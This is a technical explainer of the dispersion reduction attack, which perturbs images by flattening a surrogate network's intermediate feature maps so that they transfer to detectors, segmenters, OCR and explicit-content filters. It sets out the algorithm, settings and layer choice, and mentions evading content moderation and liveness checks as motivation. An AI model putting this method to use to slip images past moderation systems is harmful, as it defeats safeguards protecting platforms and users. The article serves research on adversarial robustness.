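# Dispersion reduction attacks: flattening intermediate feature maps to disrupt many vision tasks

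## Adversarial perturbations, surrogate models and transfer between vision tasks

Dispersion reduction (DR) alters a photograph slightly so that computer-vision systems fail to recognise what is in it. The alteration is computed on an ordinary, freely available image classifier, by pushing the numbers inside one of its middle layers towards a single value. *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples With Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, CVPR 2020) presented the method. It reported that the altered pictures also disrupt systems built for other tasks, such as drawing boxes round objects, assigning a category to every pixel, reading text and flagging sexual content, even though the computation uses no information about those tasks.

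### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model handles it wrongly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition for a classifier, a model that assigns one label to an image. If the classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x^*$ close to $x$ that receives a different label. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and non-targeted if any wrong label will do.

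Most of the work discussed here keeps an adversarial image close to the original with a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. The DR papers mainly set $\epsilon = 16$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and every value in the image may change by that much at once.

Researchers describe the visibility of such changes differently. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, call a budget of 15 imperceptible. Lu and colleagues, who proposed DR, more cautiously call 16 "less perceptible", and they say in their supplement that people cannot see a perturbation of 8 without the original for comparison. It seems safer to treat the images in the main DR experiments as lightly degraded than as perfect copies.

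### Surrogates, targets and backbones

An attacker usually needs a gradient to find a damaging perturbation. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower some quantity that the model computes. Computing it requires the model's internal weights, which commercial services do not release, so the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an openly available network, and submits the resulting image to the target, the system under attack. The image's effect on the target is called transfer. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. That explanation fits classifiers with a common set of labels, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a target that outputs a set of boxes or a line of text.

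A classifier and a detector may resemble each other in the layers before their outputs. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the output of the layer before it. The strength of a filter's response at one position is an activation, and all the activations from one layer form a feature map. In VGG-16, an older classifier used as one of the surrogates for DR, the layer conv3.3 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 grids of 56 by 56, or about 800,000 activations. Filters in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers to larger and more specific ones.

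Object detectors and segmentation models (which assign a category to each pixel) usually use a network of this kind as their first stage, called the backbone. Later layers use its output to produce boxes or pixel categories. Engineers often initialize the backbone with the weights of a trained classifier.

"Cross-task transfer" in the DR experiments means that the surrogate and target models perform different tasks, but their internals can still be rather similar. The surrogates were VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Of the seven targets listed in the supplement, five have shallower ResNets as backbones. Three of these are detectors with a ResNet-50 (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet), and two are segmentation models with a ResNet-101 (DeepLabv3 and FCN). The other two targets are YOLOv3, which uses DarkNet-53, and SSD, which uses MobileNet.

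### Four attacks that raise a classifier's loss

Lu and colleagues compared DR with four existing attacks. All four use a loss $J(x, y)$, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's probability for the correct label $y$ falls. Each attack searches for the image within the budget that maximizes this loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as a general test of robustness, does this in many small steps:

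$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

Each pixel value moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any value outside the permitted range back into it. The search commonly starts at a random point inside that range. PGD is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

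Taking many steps hurts transfer because the perturbation overfits to the surrogate. Xie and colleagues measured this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 15, using I-FGSM, an iterative attack that differs from PGD mainly in lacking the random start (*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, 2025). I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception-v3, on 99.9% of the images, but fooled the related network Inception-v4 on only 14.8%. A single-step attack fooled the surrogate less often (64.6%) and Inception-v4 more often (23.5%).

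The other three baselines aim to reduce this overfitting. MI-FGSM, the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, adds up the gradients from earlier steps, each scaled to a common size, and follows the running total instead of the latest gradient. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, momentum raised transfer to Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 36.6%.

DIM, the diverse inputs method of Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, typically on half of the steps, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel positions. The DR papers describe the version with momentum, which reached 63.9%. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) later found that random resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate is a robust model. The DR comparisons used standard pretrained classifiers, so this finding gives no particular reason to doubt their DIM baseline.

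TI-DIM adds a technique from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019), which seeks a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. Computing this directly for shifts of up to ten pixels in each direction would take 441 gradients per step. Averaging a single gradient over neighbouring pixels gives nearly the same result if the network responds similarly to slightly shifted images. Dong, Pang and colleagues designed the technique to beat defended classifiers, which rely on different regions of an image from undefended ones, and reported an average success rate of 82% against eight defences.

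All four attacks need a label that is among the surrogate's classes. This requirement is easy to meet when the target is another classifier with the same classes, but for other tasks a suitable label may not exist. An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 categories, and no single category is the right answer for a street scene with a bus, four pedestrians and a shop sign. The loss also measures only classification error, so a perturbation that changes "tabby cat" to "lynx" succeeds completely on the classifier, even though a detector might still find an animal in the same place. Confusing a cat with a lynx also has no bearing on whether a text recognition model can read a sign.

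This is a handicap, but probably not a disqualifying one. An attacker without a label can use the surrogate's own prediction instead. The gradient of a classification loss also passes back through the early layers, so raising that loss may damage features that other tasks need. In the DR papers' own tests, the four baselines lowered the scores of detectors and segmentation models, often by a lot. The papers therefore need to show that dropping the label does more damage for the same budget.

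### The threat model

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) divides a threat model into the adversary's goal, the changes the adversary can make, and the adversary's knowledge of the model. In DR, the adversary can make any change within the pixel budget. The adversary's goal and knowledge are more unusual.

The DR papers assume that the attacker knows very little about the target. The attacker cannot see the target's weights and receives no feedback from it on trial images. This rules out a common approach to attacking a hidden model, in which the attacker sends it many images and trains a surrogate to imitate its answers. Lu and colleagues instead use an unmodified public classifier as the surrogate. Their attacker also has no correct labels for the images and may not even know which tasks the target performs. These last two conditions distinguish DR from the four baselines,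 which can also work without queries.

The goal is to get one image past several different kinds of detection systems. Lu and colleagues give two examples. In the first, illicit advertisers embed web addresses in pornographic pictures, and a platform screens uploads with both a text reader and an explicit-content filter. Either system can block the picture, so the attacker has to fool both. In the second, a face-recognition login first runs a liveness detector meant to reject photographs of a face.

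DR suits the first case better than the second. Someone trying to break into an account needs the liveness detector to output "live" and the face matcher to output "match". An attack that only removes recognisable features from an image offers no obvious way to produce those specific outputs.

The Google Cloud Vision experiments also do not fully match the stated goal, because they scored each service separately and used different image collections for explicit content, text and ordinary objects. High failure rates on each service make joint failure plausible, but they do not show how often it happens. If two services each fail on 65% of the same set of images, both could fail together on anywhere from 30% to 65% of them.

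### How the damage is scored

Researchers usually measure attacks on classifiers by success rate, where higher means a stronger attack. The DR papers mostly report how well the target model performs under attack, so lower scores indicate a stronger attack.

Both of the main scores rest on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right category and its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) then rewards a detector for finding the objects and for ranking its correct boxes above its mistakes. Suppose that a test set contains two dogs and the detector offers three "dog" boxes, of which the most confident is right, the next wrong and the last right. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, which averages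 to 0.83. If the same calculation for cats gives 0.50, the mean over the two categories is 0.67, or 67 on the scale of 100 that the papers use. (Benchmarks differ in the details of the averaging.)

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) applies the same ratio to segmentation. For example, suppose 40 pixels in a 100-pixel picture belong to a sheep, and the model marks 40 pixels as sheep, 30 of them correctly. The true and predicted regions share 30 pixels and together cover 50, so the IoU for "sheep" is 0.60. The IoU for the background is 50/70, or 0.71, and the mIoU is the average of the two, about 0.66.

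These scores require correct answers to compare against, which are sometimes unavailable. Many ImageNet photographs have no hand-drawn boxes or pixel categories, and Google's labels do not match those of the public datasets. In such cases, the experiments use a relative score, which treats the target's own output on the clean image as correct. Suppose a detector finds a dog and a chair in the clean image, but the chair is really a small table. If it finds only the "chair" after the attack, in the same place, its average precision is 100 for chairs and 0 for dogs, so its relative mAP is 50. The wrong "chair" label counts as correct because the detector gave the same label on the clean image.

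The clean image scores 100 by definition, so a relative score measures how much the output changed. It is not comparable with an ordinary mAP, where a detector scores well below 100 even on clean images.

### Where the idea came from

The first version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), was a May 2019 preprint from Baidu X-Lab and Syracuse University. Its main experiment tested the attack on four Google Cloud Vision services and compared it with MI-FGSM and DIM. A longer preprint by Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) followed in November 2019, with almost the same title and a partly different list of authors. It added large comparisons on public detectors and segmentation models, the PGD and TI-DIM baselines, and a mathematical argument for why the attack should work. This second version was published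 at CVPR in June 2020.

The November preprint gives the same Google Cloud Vision figures as the May one, so the two count as one experiment. The later versions also claim to be the first study of cross-task attacks, but that claim should be read narrowly, because their survey of related work cites earlier findings of transfer between models designed for different tasks.

Dispersion reduction began with an analogy to photographs, where objects become hard to tell apart if the contrast is low enough. Jia and colleagues presumed that lowering the "contrast" of a feature map would have a similar effect on the layers that take it as input. They also hypothesized that early layers extract similar simple features across vision models, which would allow an attack built on a classifier to disrupt a detector or a text recognition model. They measured contrast by the standard deviation of the activations,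 mainly because it is simple.

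## The dispersion objective and the attack algorithm

Jia and colleagues turned the contrast analogy into an optimization problem. Given a photograph $x$, the attacker looks for a nearby image $x'$ that makes the standard deviation of one layer's activations as small as possible:

$$\min_{x'} \; g\big(f_k(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$f_k(x')$ is the feature map that layer $k$ of the surrogate produces for $x'$, and $g$ is the standard deviation. The constraint sets the perturbation budget by limiting $\|x'-x\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value. The formula does not use the surrogate's final output, so the attacker can ignore every layer after $k$.

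For a feature map with $n$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and mean $\bar a$, the standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{Std}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The objective reaches its minimum of 0 only when all the activations are equal. Their shared value doesn't matter, so a map of zeros and a map of fives both score 0. Pulling the activations towards one another lowers the objective, and so does scaling them all down, because halving every activation also halves the standard deviation.

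### The gradient

To lower the standard deviation, the attacker needs to know how it responds to each activation. Write $S$ for the sum of squared deviations, so that $\mathrm{Std} = \sqrt{S/(n-1)}$. Raising one activation $a_j$ also raises the mean slightly, but this side effect cancels out because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves $\partial S/\partial a_j = 2(a_j - \bar a)$, and differentiating the square root gives

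$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Std}}{\partial a_j} = \frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}\cdot\frac{2(a_j-\bar a)}{n-1} = \frac{a_j-\bar a}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

Activations above the mean have positive derivatives and those below have negative ones, so a step against the gradient moves them all towards the mean, with the most distant moving furthest.

For example, a layer with four activations, $a = (4, 0, 1, 3)$, has a mean of 2 and deviations of $(2, -2, -1, 1)$, whose squares add up to 10. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{10/3}$, or about 1.83, and its gradient is about $(0.37, -0.37, -0.18, 0.18)$. If the attacker could change the activations directly, subtracting this gradient once would give $(3.63, 0.37, 1.18, 2.82)$ and reduce the standard deviation to 1.49. The mean would stay at 2, and further steps would bring all four values closer to it.

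Jia and colleagues give this gradient correctly, in a slightly different form. The version in the CVPR paper is too large by a factor of $2\sqrt{n-1}$. This error changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it doesn't affect the method.

Using variance instead of standard deviation, an alternative that Jia and colleagues mention, would also make little difference. The gradient of the variance is the gradient of the standard deviation multiplied by $2\,\mathrm{Std}(a)$, so an attack that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient would take the same steps with either measure.

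### From activations to pixels

In reality the attacker can change only the pixels. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, combines the gradient above with the sensitivity of each activation to each pixel value $x_p$:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{a_j-\bar a}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)}\cdot\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_p}$$

One pixel influences thousands of activations in a middle layer. Changing it may move some of them closer to the mean and others further away, and the net effect is the sum of these changes. The mean of the map can also drift, so the real attack is more complicated than the four-number example.

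The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the clean image.
2. Run the current image through the surrogate as far as layer $k$ and take the feature map.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the map.
4. Backpropagate to find its derivative with respect to every pixel value.
5. Move the pixel values against the gradient.
6. Clip any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the nearest permitted one.
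7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of iterations.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 16 and each step moves it by 4. If the derivative stays positive, the value falls to 116, 112, 108 and 104. A fifth step would take it to 100, but clipping returns it to 104. The value can still rise if the derivative changes sign, which may happen because the other pixels are changing too.

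The published pseudocode clips each pixel only to keep its change within the budget. A pixel value of 250 could then rise to 266, which an ordinary image file cannot store, so a working program must also keep every value between 0 and 255.

### Two sets of optimiser settings

The experiments used two different rules for step 5.

| | Public detectors and segmentation models | Google Cloud Vision |
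|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Fixed step size of 4 | Adam, learning rate 0.05 |
| Iterations | 100 | Not stated |
| Budget | 16 | 16 |
| Surrogates | VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 | VGG-16, ResNet-152 |

For the public models, the pseudocode in Lu and colleagues subtracts the gradient from the image, with no step size or sign function. The experiments cannot have used exactly this update, because it would barely change the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose that shifting each of them by one unit in its most helpful direction would lower the standard deviation by 1, which is generous given that the standard deviations the paper plots for VGG-16 are no higher than 2. The derivatives would then average about 0.000007. After 100 steps, even with the gradient multiplied by 4, a typical pixel value would have moved by less than 0.003.

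The dispersion reduction attack most likely uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and moves each pixel value by 4 per step. The baseline attacks, which use the sign, were also run with a step size of 4.

A step of 4 is large for a budget of 16, since four updates in the same direction use all of it. The remaining 96 iterations can only revise the pattern within the permitted range. Because the attack starts at the clean image and the budget is a multiple of the step, each pixel value ends up either unchanged or 4, 8, 12 or 16 units higher or lower, except for values near 0 or 255.

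Fewer, smaller steps gave similar results. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues report DR with a step size of 1 and 20 iterations on COCO, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. YOLOv3 scored 21.2 mAP, against 19.8 with the main settings, and Faster R-CNN scored 2.9 against 2.5. The difference was larger for the segmentation model DeepLabv3, which scored 20.8 mIoU against 17.2.

In *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021) tested iteration counts for a related attack that raises the standard deviation instead of lowering it. They judged 100 iterations sufficient and saw no good reason to go beyond 500.

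Adam, the optimiser in the Google experiments, adapts the step for each pixel value. It keeps running averages of the recent gradients and of their squares, and multiplies the learning rate by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If a pixel's gradient stays steady, this ratio is close to 1 and the pixel moves by about the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, its average is close to zero and the pixel barely moves, whereas a sign-based step would still move it by the full 4 units.

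Jia and colleagues set the first averaging constant to 0.98, so the update reflects roughly the last 50 gradients. This averaging works much like the momentum in MI-FGSM, but in the Google comparison DR differed from MI-FGSM and DIM in its optimiser as well as its loss.

### Details that the papers leave open

Reproducing the attack exactly requires a few more settings. The README of erbloo's *Dispersion Reduction Attack* repository, the code release for the CVPR paper, refers readers to an example notebook but does not list them. Other evidence settles some of them fairly well.

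At a learning rate of 0.05, the number of Adam steps needed depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a pixel needs about 320 steps in the same direction to use a budget of 16. If they run from 0 to 1, each step equals almost 13 units on the larger scale, so two steps are enough. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, rescales pixels to the range from 0 to 1 when it prepares images for VGG-16, which makes the smaller scale plausible.

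Jia and colleagues also omit the iteration count for DR, although they give 20 for DIM and MI-FGSM. Twenty Adam steps on the larger scale would move a pixel by only about 1 unit, which seems too little to cause the damage they report. So they probably used the 0-to-1 scale or ran the attack for several hundred steps.

A feature map has many channels, one for each filter. DR is better read as reducing the standard deviation of the whole map than that of each channel separately, because Jia and colleagues state that the optimum occurs when every element of the map has the same value. Suppose that one channel holds the values (5, 5) and another holds (1, 1). Each channel is perfectly flat, so an attack that treated the channels separately would have nothing left to reduce. The standard deviation over all four values is 2.31, so an attack on the whole map would still push the channels toward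 the same value.

In the supplement, Lu and colleagues also tested flattening only part of the map. In one variant, they reduced the standard deviation of only the highest 20% of activations. In another, they placed a box half the height and width of the map over the most active area, flattened the activations inside it, and perturbed only the matching part of the image. The tests used COCO images and ran for 20 iterations with a step size of 1, and lower scores mean more damage.

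| Surrogate | Part of the map | YOLOv3 (mAP) | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | DeepLabv3 (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Whole map | 21.2 | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| VGG-16 | Highest 20% | 44.6 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| VGG-16 | Box | 21.6 | 3.2 | 21.3 |
| Inception-v3 | Whole map | 24.8 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Highest 20% | 31.5 | 16.4 | 26.7 |
| Inception-v3 | Box | 29.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| ResNet-152 | Whole map | 24.3 | 3.1 | 26.7 |
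| ResNet-152 | Highest 20% | 43.7 | 17.6 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Box | 27.5 | 3.6 | 28.4 |

The weakness of the 20% variant makes sense, because making the strong activations equal to one another still leaves them far above the rest. For example, replacing the two highest values in the vector (4, 0, 1, 3) with their average gives (3.5, 0, 1, 3.5), which only lowers the overall standard deviation from 1.83 to 1.78.

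More surprisingly, when VGG-16 was the surrogate, perturbing only a box covering a quarter of the image did almost as much damage as perturbing all of it, even though COCO photographs often contain objects in several places. The supplement does not break the scores down by object location, so it is hard to tell whether the attack also hid objects outside the box.

The attack can measure dispersion before or after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* places a ReLU after every convolution. If the attack measures dispersion after the ReLU, a negative filter response counts as zero and passes no gradient back, so the attack does not act on it. If it measures dispersion before the ReLU, strongly negative responses would be among the values it tries to raise.

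In a chart in the CVPR paper, Lu and colleagues label two curves "DR-12" and "DR-14". PyTorch numbers the layers of VGG-16 from 0, including the ReLUs and pooling layers. Under that numbering, 12 is the convolution conv3.2 and 14 is conv3.3, which suggests that they took the values before the ReLU. But PyTorch's ReLU here overwrites its input in memory, so a program that stored the output of layer 14 and kept running the network could end up measuring the values after the ReLU. It is therefore unclear which values they used.

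### Choosing the layer

The attacker also has to choose the layer $k$. Jia and colleagues tested a shallow, a middle and a deep layer in each of two surrogates, using 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They measured the mAP of two detectors and the accuracy of two classifiers.

| Surrogate and layer | YOLOv3 (mAP) | RetinaNet (mAP) | DenseNet (accuracy) | Inception-v3 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
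| VGG-16, shallow (conv1.2) | 42.3 | 31.8 | 29.3% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16, middle (conv3.3) | 33.8 | 18.3 | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| VGG-16, deep (conv5.1) | 41.5 | 34.0 | 44.8% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | 57.3 | 28.3 | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-152, middle (conv3.8.3) | 41.6 | 29.5 | 34.7% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-152, deep (conv5.3.3) | 38.5 | 20.5 | 41.5% | 28.4% |

They concluded that middle layers transfer better and used conv3.3 and conv3.8.3 from then on. The table supports this for VGG-16, where attacking the middle layer did the most damage to three of the four targets, including both detectors. For ResNet-152, it supports this only when the target is a classifier. Attacking the deep ResNet-152 layer lowered RetinaNet to 20.5 and YOLOv3 to 38.5, compared with 29.5 and 41.6 for the middle layer. Even the shallow layer did slightly more damage to RetinaNet than the middle one. These detector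 results are a problem for the method because its main purpose is to transfer from classification to other tasks.

The "middle" layers are also at different relative depths in the two networks. In VGG-16, conv3.3 is the seventh of 13 convolutions, about halfway through. In ResNet-152, conv3.8.3 is roughly the 34th of 151 convolutions on the main path, less than a quarter of the way through, and the deep layer in the table is the last. The test therefore skipped more than 100 consecutive convolutions in ResNet-152, and the best layer for attacking detectors could easily be among them.

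Lu and colleagues later ran a finer test on VGG-16, attacking each convolution from conv2.1 to conv5.3 on images from the PASCAL VOC2012 validation set. YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3 all lost more performance when the attack used a middle layer, where the standard deviation also fell furthest. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pixel budget limits how much an attack can change the early layers, while the last layers start with a small standard deviation that cannot fall much further.

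The paper proposes using this drop to choose a layer, which is useful because an attacker can measure it on the surrogate alone. Choosing the layer by its effect on YOLOv3 or DeepLabv3 requires access to those models' results, which the threat model rules out. Both models are also targets in the main experiments.

However, the evidence for the guide comes from one network. The guide may also be biased towards layers with large activations, because a layer whose standard deviation starts at 0.4 cannot fall by more than 0.4, even if the attack flattens it completely. For Inception-v3, the attack used the last layer of the first group of Inception blocks ("group A"), but neither the CVPR paper nor its supplement reports a layer test for that surrogate.

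Haleta and colleagues provide some independent support for attacking middle layers. They attacked each convolution in turn in VGG-16, ResNet-101, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2, and measured the effect on other ImageNet classifiers. As the attacked layer got deeper, transfer rose and then fell, while damage to the surrogate tended to keep rising. The peak in transfer was clear only for VGG-16. Results for the other three networks fluctuated from layer to layer, which they tentatively attribute to skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past several layers) and to the mixture of filter sizes inside Inception blocks.

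Their attack raised dispersion, and this test covered only classifiers, so its results cannot explain the ResNet-152 detector scores. For later experiments they chose a layer about 45% of the way through the surrogate. In ResNet-152 that would be around the 68th convolution, in the long stretch that Jia and colleagues did not test.

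## Why flattening a feature map should weaken later layers

Flattening layer $k$ harms a model only if the layers after $k$ give worse outputs when they receive a flatter map. To explain why they should, Lu and colleagues supplement the contrast analogy with a short derivation. They adapted it from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in which small perturbations do great damage to a linear model by aligning with its weights. DR does not use the weights of any later layer, so Lu and colleagues have to assume that the activations already resemble those weights.

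### The covariance argument

The derivation treats a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a single linear layer. The extractor turns the image into activations $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the linear layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of those activations. For the correct class $c$, with weights $w_c$, the logit is $y_c = w_c \cdot a$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

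Suppose that the attack moves the activations a small step against the gradient of their standard deviation, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. The logit then changes by

$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{c,i}\,\frac{a_i-\bar a}{(n-1)\,\mathrm{Std}(a)} = -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a)$ is the sample covariance between the weights and the activations. It is positive when the class's larger weights tend to fall on the more active units. In that case, flattening lowers the correct logit.

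The November 2019 preprint and the CVPR paper both give the change in the logit as $-2\alpha\sqrt{n-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c,a)/\mathrm{Std}(a)$. The extra factor of $2\sqrt{n-1}$ comes from the paper's incorrect gradient. With activations $(4, 0, 1, 3)$, weights $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the logit falls by 0.91, but the published formula gives a fall of 3.16. For the roughly 800,000 activations in conv3.3 of VGG-16, the formula overstates the change by a factor of nearly 1,800.

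The correction doesn't change the sign of the effect, which is what the argument mainly depends on, but the size of the effect is less certain. Lu and colleagues say that the logit could fall a lot if the feature extractor is sensitive to small changes in the image, but the fall also depends on how strongly the weights and activations are correlated. If the activations move a total distance $d$ towards their mean, the logit falls by $d\,\|w_c-\bar w_c\mathbf{1}\|\,\rho$, where $\rho$ is that correlation. Moving them the same distance in the direction opposite to the weights would lower the logit by $d\,\|w_c\|$, the largest drop possible for a change of that length.

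In the four-number example, the correlation is 0.95, so flattening is about 91% as effective as the best possible change. With a correlation of 0.1, flattening would be at most 10% as effective. The paper does not measure this correlation in a real network.

### When the covariance is not positive

Lu and colleagues infer that the weights and activations are "highly aligned" from the fact that the correct class has the largest logit. A large logit does not guarantee a positive covariance, however, because

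$$w_c \cdot a = (n-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c, a) + n\,\bar w_c\,\bar a$$

The second term depends only on the average weight and the average activation. A class with weights $(1, 2, 2, 1)$ has a logit of 9 for the activations $(4, 0, 1, 3)$, but the covariance between its weights and the activations is $-1$. Halving the spread of the activations, to $(3, 1, 1.5, 2.5)$, raises the logit to 10.5.

If the weights average zero, the second term is zero, so every positive logit comes with a positive covariance. This case matches the contrast analogy most closely. For example, the filter $(-1, 2, -1)$ responds to a value that stands out from its neighbours. If the map has a mean of 2, a patch of $(1, 5, 1)$ produces a response of 8. Halving the map's spread around that mean changes the patch to $(1.5, 3.5, 1.5)$ and halves the response to 4.

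A filter's bias, a constant added to its response, can make the effect much larger. With a bias of $-6$, halving the contrast lowers this filter's output from 2 to $-2$, which a ReLU turns into 0. Several layers of such filters could turn a moderate loss of contrast in the middle of a network into a severe loss of signal near the end.

Lu and colleagues extend the argument beyond classification by letting $y_c$ stand for any activation that is useful for a task. They conclude that the attack "always" reduces such an activation if it is large for natural images. That conclusion depends on the same positive covariance, so "often" would be safer.

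The simplified step also pulls every activation towards the mean, but real pixel changes need not do this to lower the standard deviation. For example, moving from $(4, 0, 1, 3)$ to $(4, 0, 2, 3.5)$ reduces the standard deviation from 1.83 to 1.80 but raises the logit for the weights $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ from 7 to 7.5. The derivation shows what flattening tends to do if the attacker can move the activations fairly freely.

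The type of normalization could also matter. ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 use batch normalization, which at test time rescales activations by constants stored during training, so it does not restore lost contrast. Layer normalization, common in vision transformers, rescales each image's activations using their own mean and spread. If an attack shrank every activation towards the mean by the same fraction, a layer normalization step immediately afterwards would almost completely undo the change. Real perturbations are less uniform, so layer normalization would probably only weaken the attack.

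### Rival classes

Flattening changes the other logits as well as the correct one, so lowering the correct logit is not enough to change a classifier's answer. Suppose the correct class is "dog" and the alternatives are "cat" and "car", with the weights shown below.

| Activations | Dog $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ | Cat $(0, 1, 1, 1)$ | Car $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $(4, 0, 1, 3)$ | 7 | 4 | 3 |
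| Half the spread: $(3, 1, 1.5, 2.5)$ | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Completely flat: $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Halving the spread makes "cat" win, partly because the "cat" logit rises. The covariance between the "cat" weights and the activations is negative, so the formula that gives a lower logit for "dog" gives a higher one for "cat". If "car" were the only alternative, the classifier would still output "dog", because both logits fall and "dog" started well ahead, and even complete flattening would only make the two logits equal.

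The classifier's prediction depends on the gaps between logits. The gap between class $c$ and a rival class with weights $w_r$ changes by $-\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c - w_r, a)/\mathrm{Std}(a)$, but the published argument covers only $w_c$. If the classifier converts logits to probabilities with softmax, the covariance of $w_c$ with $a$ has no fixed meaning on its own, because adding the same vector to every class's weights can change that covariance while shifting all the logits equally and leaving every probability unchanged.

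For example, adding $(0, 3, 0, 0)$ to all three sets of weights in the table leaves the classifier's behavior unchanged, but it makes the "dog" weights $(1, 2, 0, 1)$ and their covariance with the activations negative. Halving the spread now raises the "dog" logit from 7 to 7.5. But it also raises the "cat" logit from 4 to 8, so "cat" still wins by 0.5.

An attack that uses class information can directly reduce the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) derives the best perturbation for a simplified network in which several features share the same dimensions. That perturbation follows the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, traced back to the input. DR uses no class information, so it cannot compute this difference. It can still close the gap, but only if the rival's score depends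 less than the correct class's on the pattern of strong and weak activations.

When the map is completely flat, every logit equals the mean activation multiplied by the sum of that class's weights, plus any bias. In the last row of the table, "cat" wins because its weights add up to 3, while those of "dog" and "car" add up to 1. Any other image that produced the same flat map would also be classified as "cat".

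### Objects that vanish from the output

Lower logits may harm a detector more than a classifier. A classifier always picks a category, but a detector normally discards boxes whose confidence is below a cutoff. If every score falls, the detector can miss an object even when the correct category still scores highest.

Suppose a detector computes its confidence in "dog" by subtracting 5.5 from the "dog" logit in the table and applying a sigmoid. The original activations give a confidence of 0.82. Halving their spread reduces it to 0.27, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove the box, regardless of the scores for "cat" and "car".

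This mechanism is an inference from the covariance argument, but it fits what Lu and colleagues saw in their four rows of sample images, two for detection and two for segmentation. They describe DR as performing a "vanishing attack" on both tasks and say it was more effective than the baselines on small objects. The images are illustrations, and Lu and colleagues give no count, in the paper or the supplement, of how many objects vanished and how many received the wrong label. Both kinds of error lower mAP, so the scores can't show which was more common.

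The cutoff explanation fits some target models better than others. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet score each category separately, much as in the example. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN instead make the object categories compete with a "background" category, and DeepLabv3 and FCN do the same at every pixel. For an object to vanish in these four models, "background" must outscore it, so a general drop in scores isn't enough. The background score must rise, or at least fall by less than the object's. This seems plausible because plain walls and clear skies probably also produce fairly flat feature maps.

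If cutoffs were the main cause, detectors that score categories separately might suffer most. There is little sign of that in the supplement. In its VGG-16 test with 20 small steps, RetinaNet, which scores categories separately, scored 5.9 mAP under DR, while Faster R-CNN scored 2.9. Both use a ResNet-50 backbone, but they differ in other ways, including their accuracy on clean images, so this is only weak evidence against the cutoff explanation.

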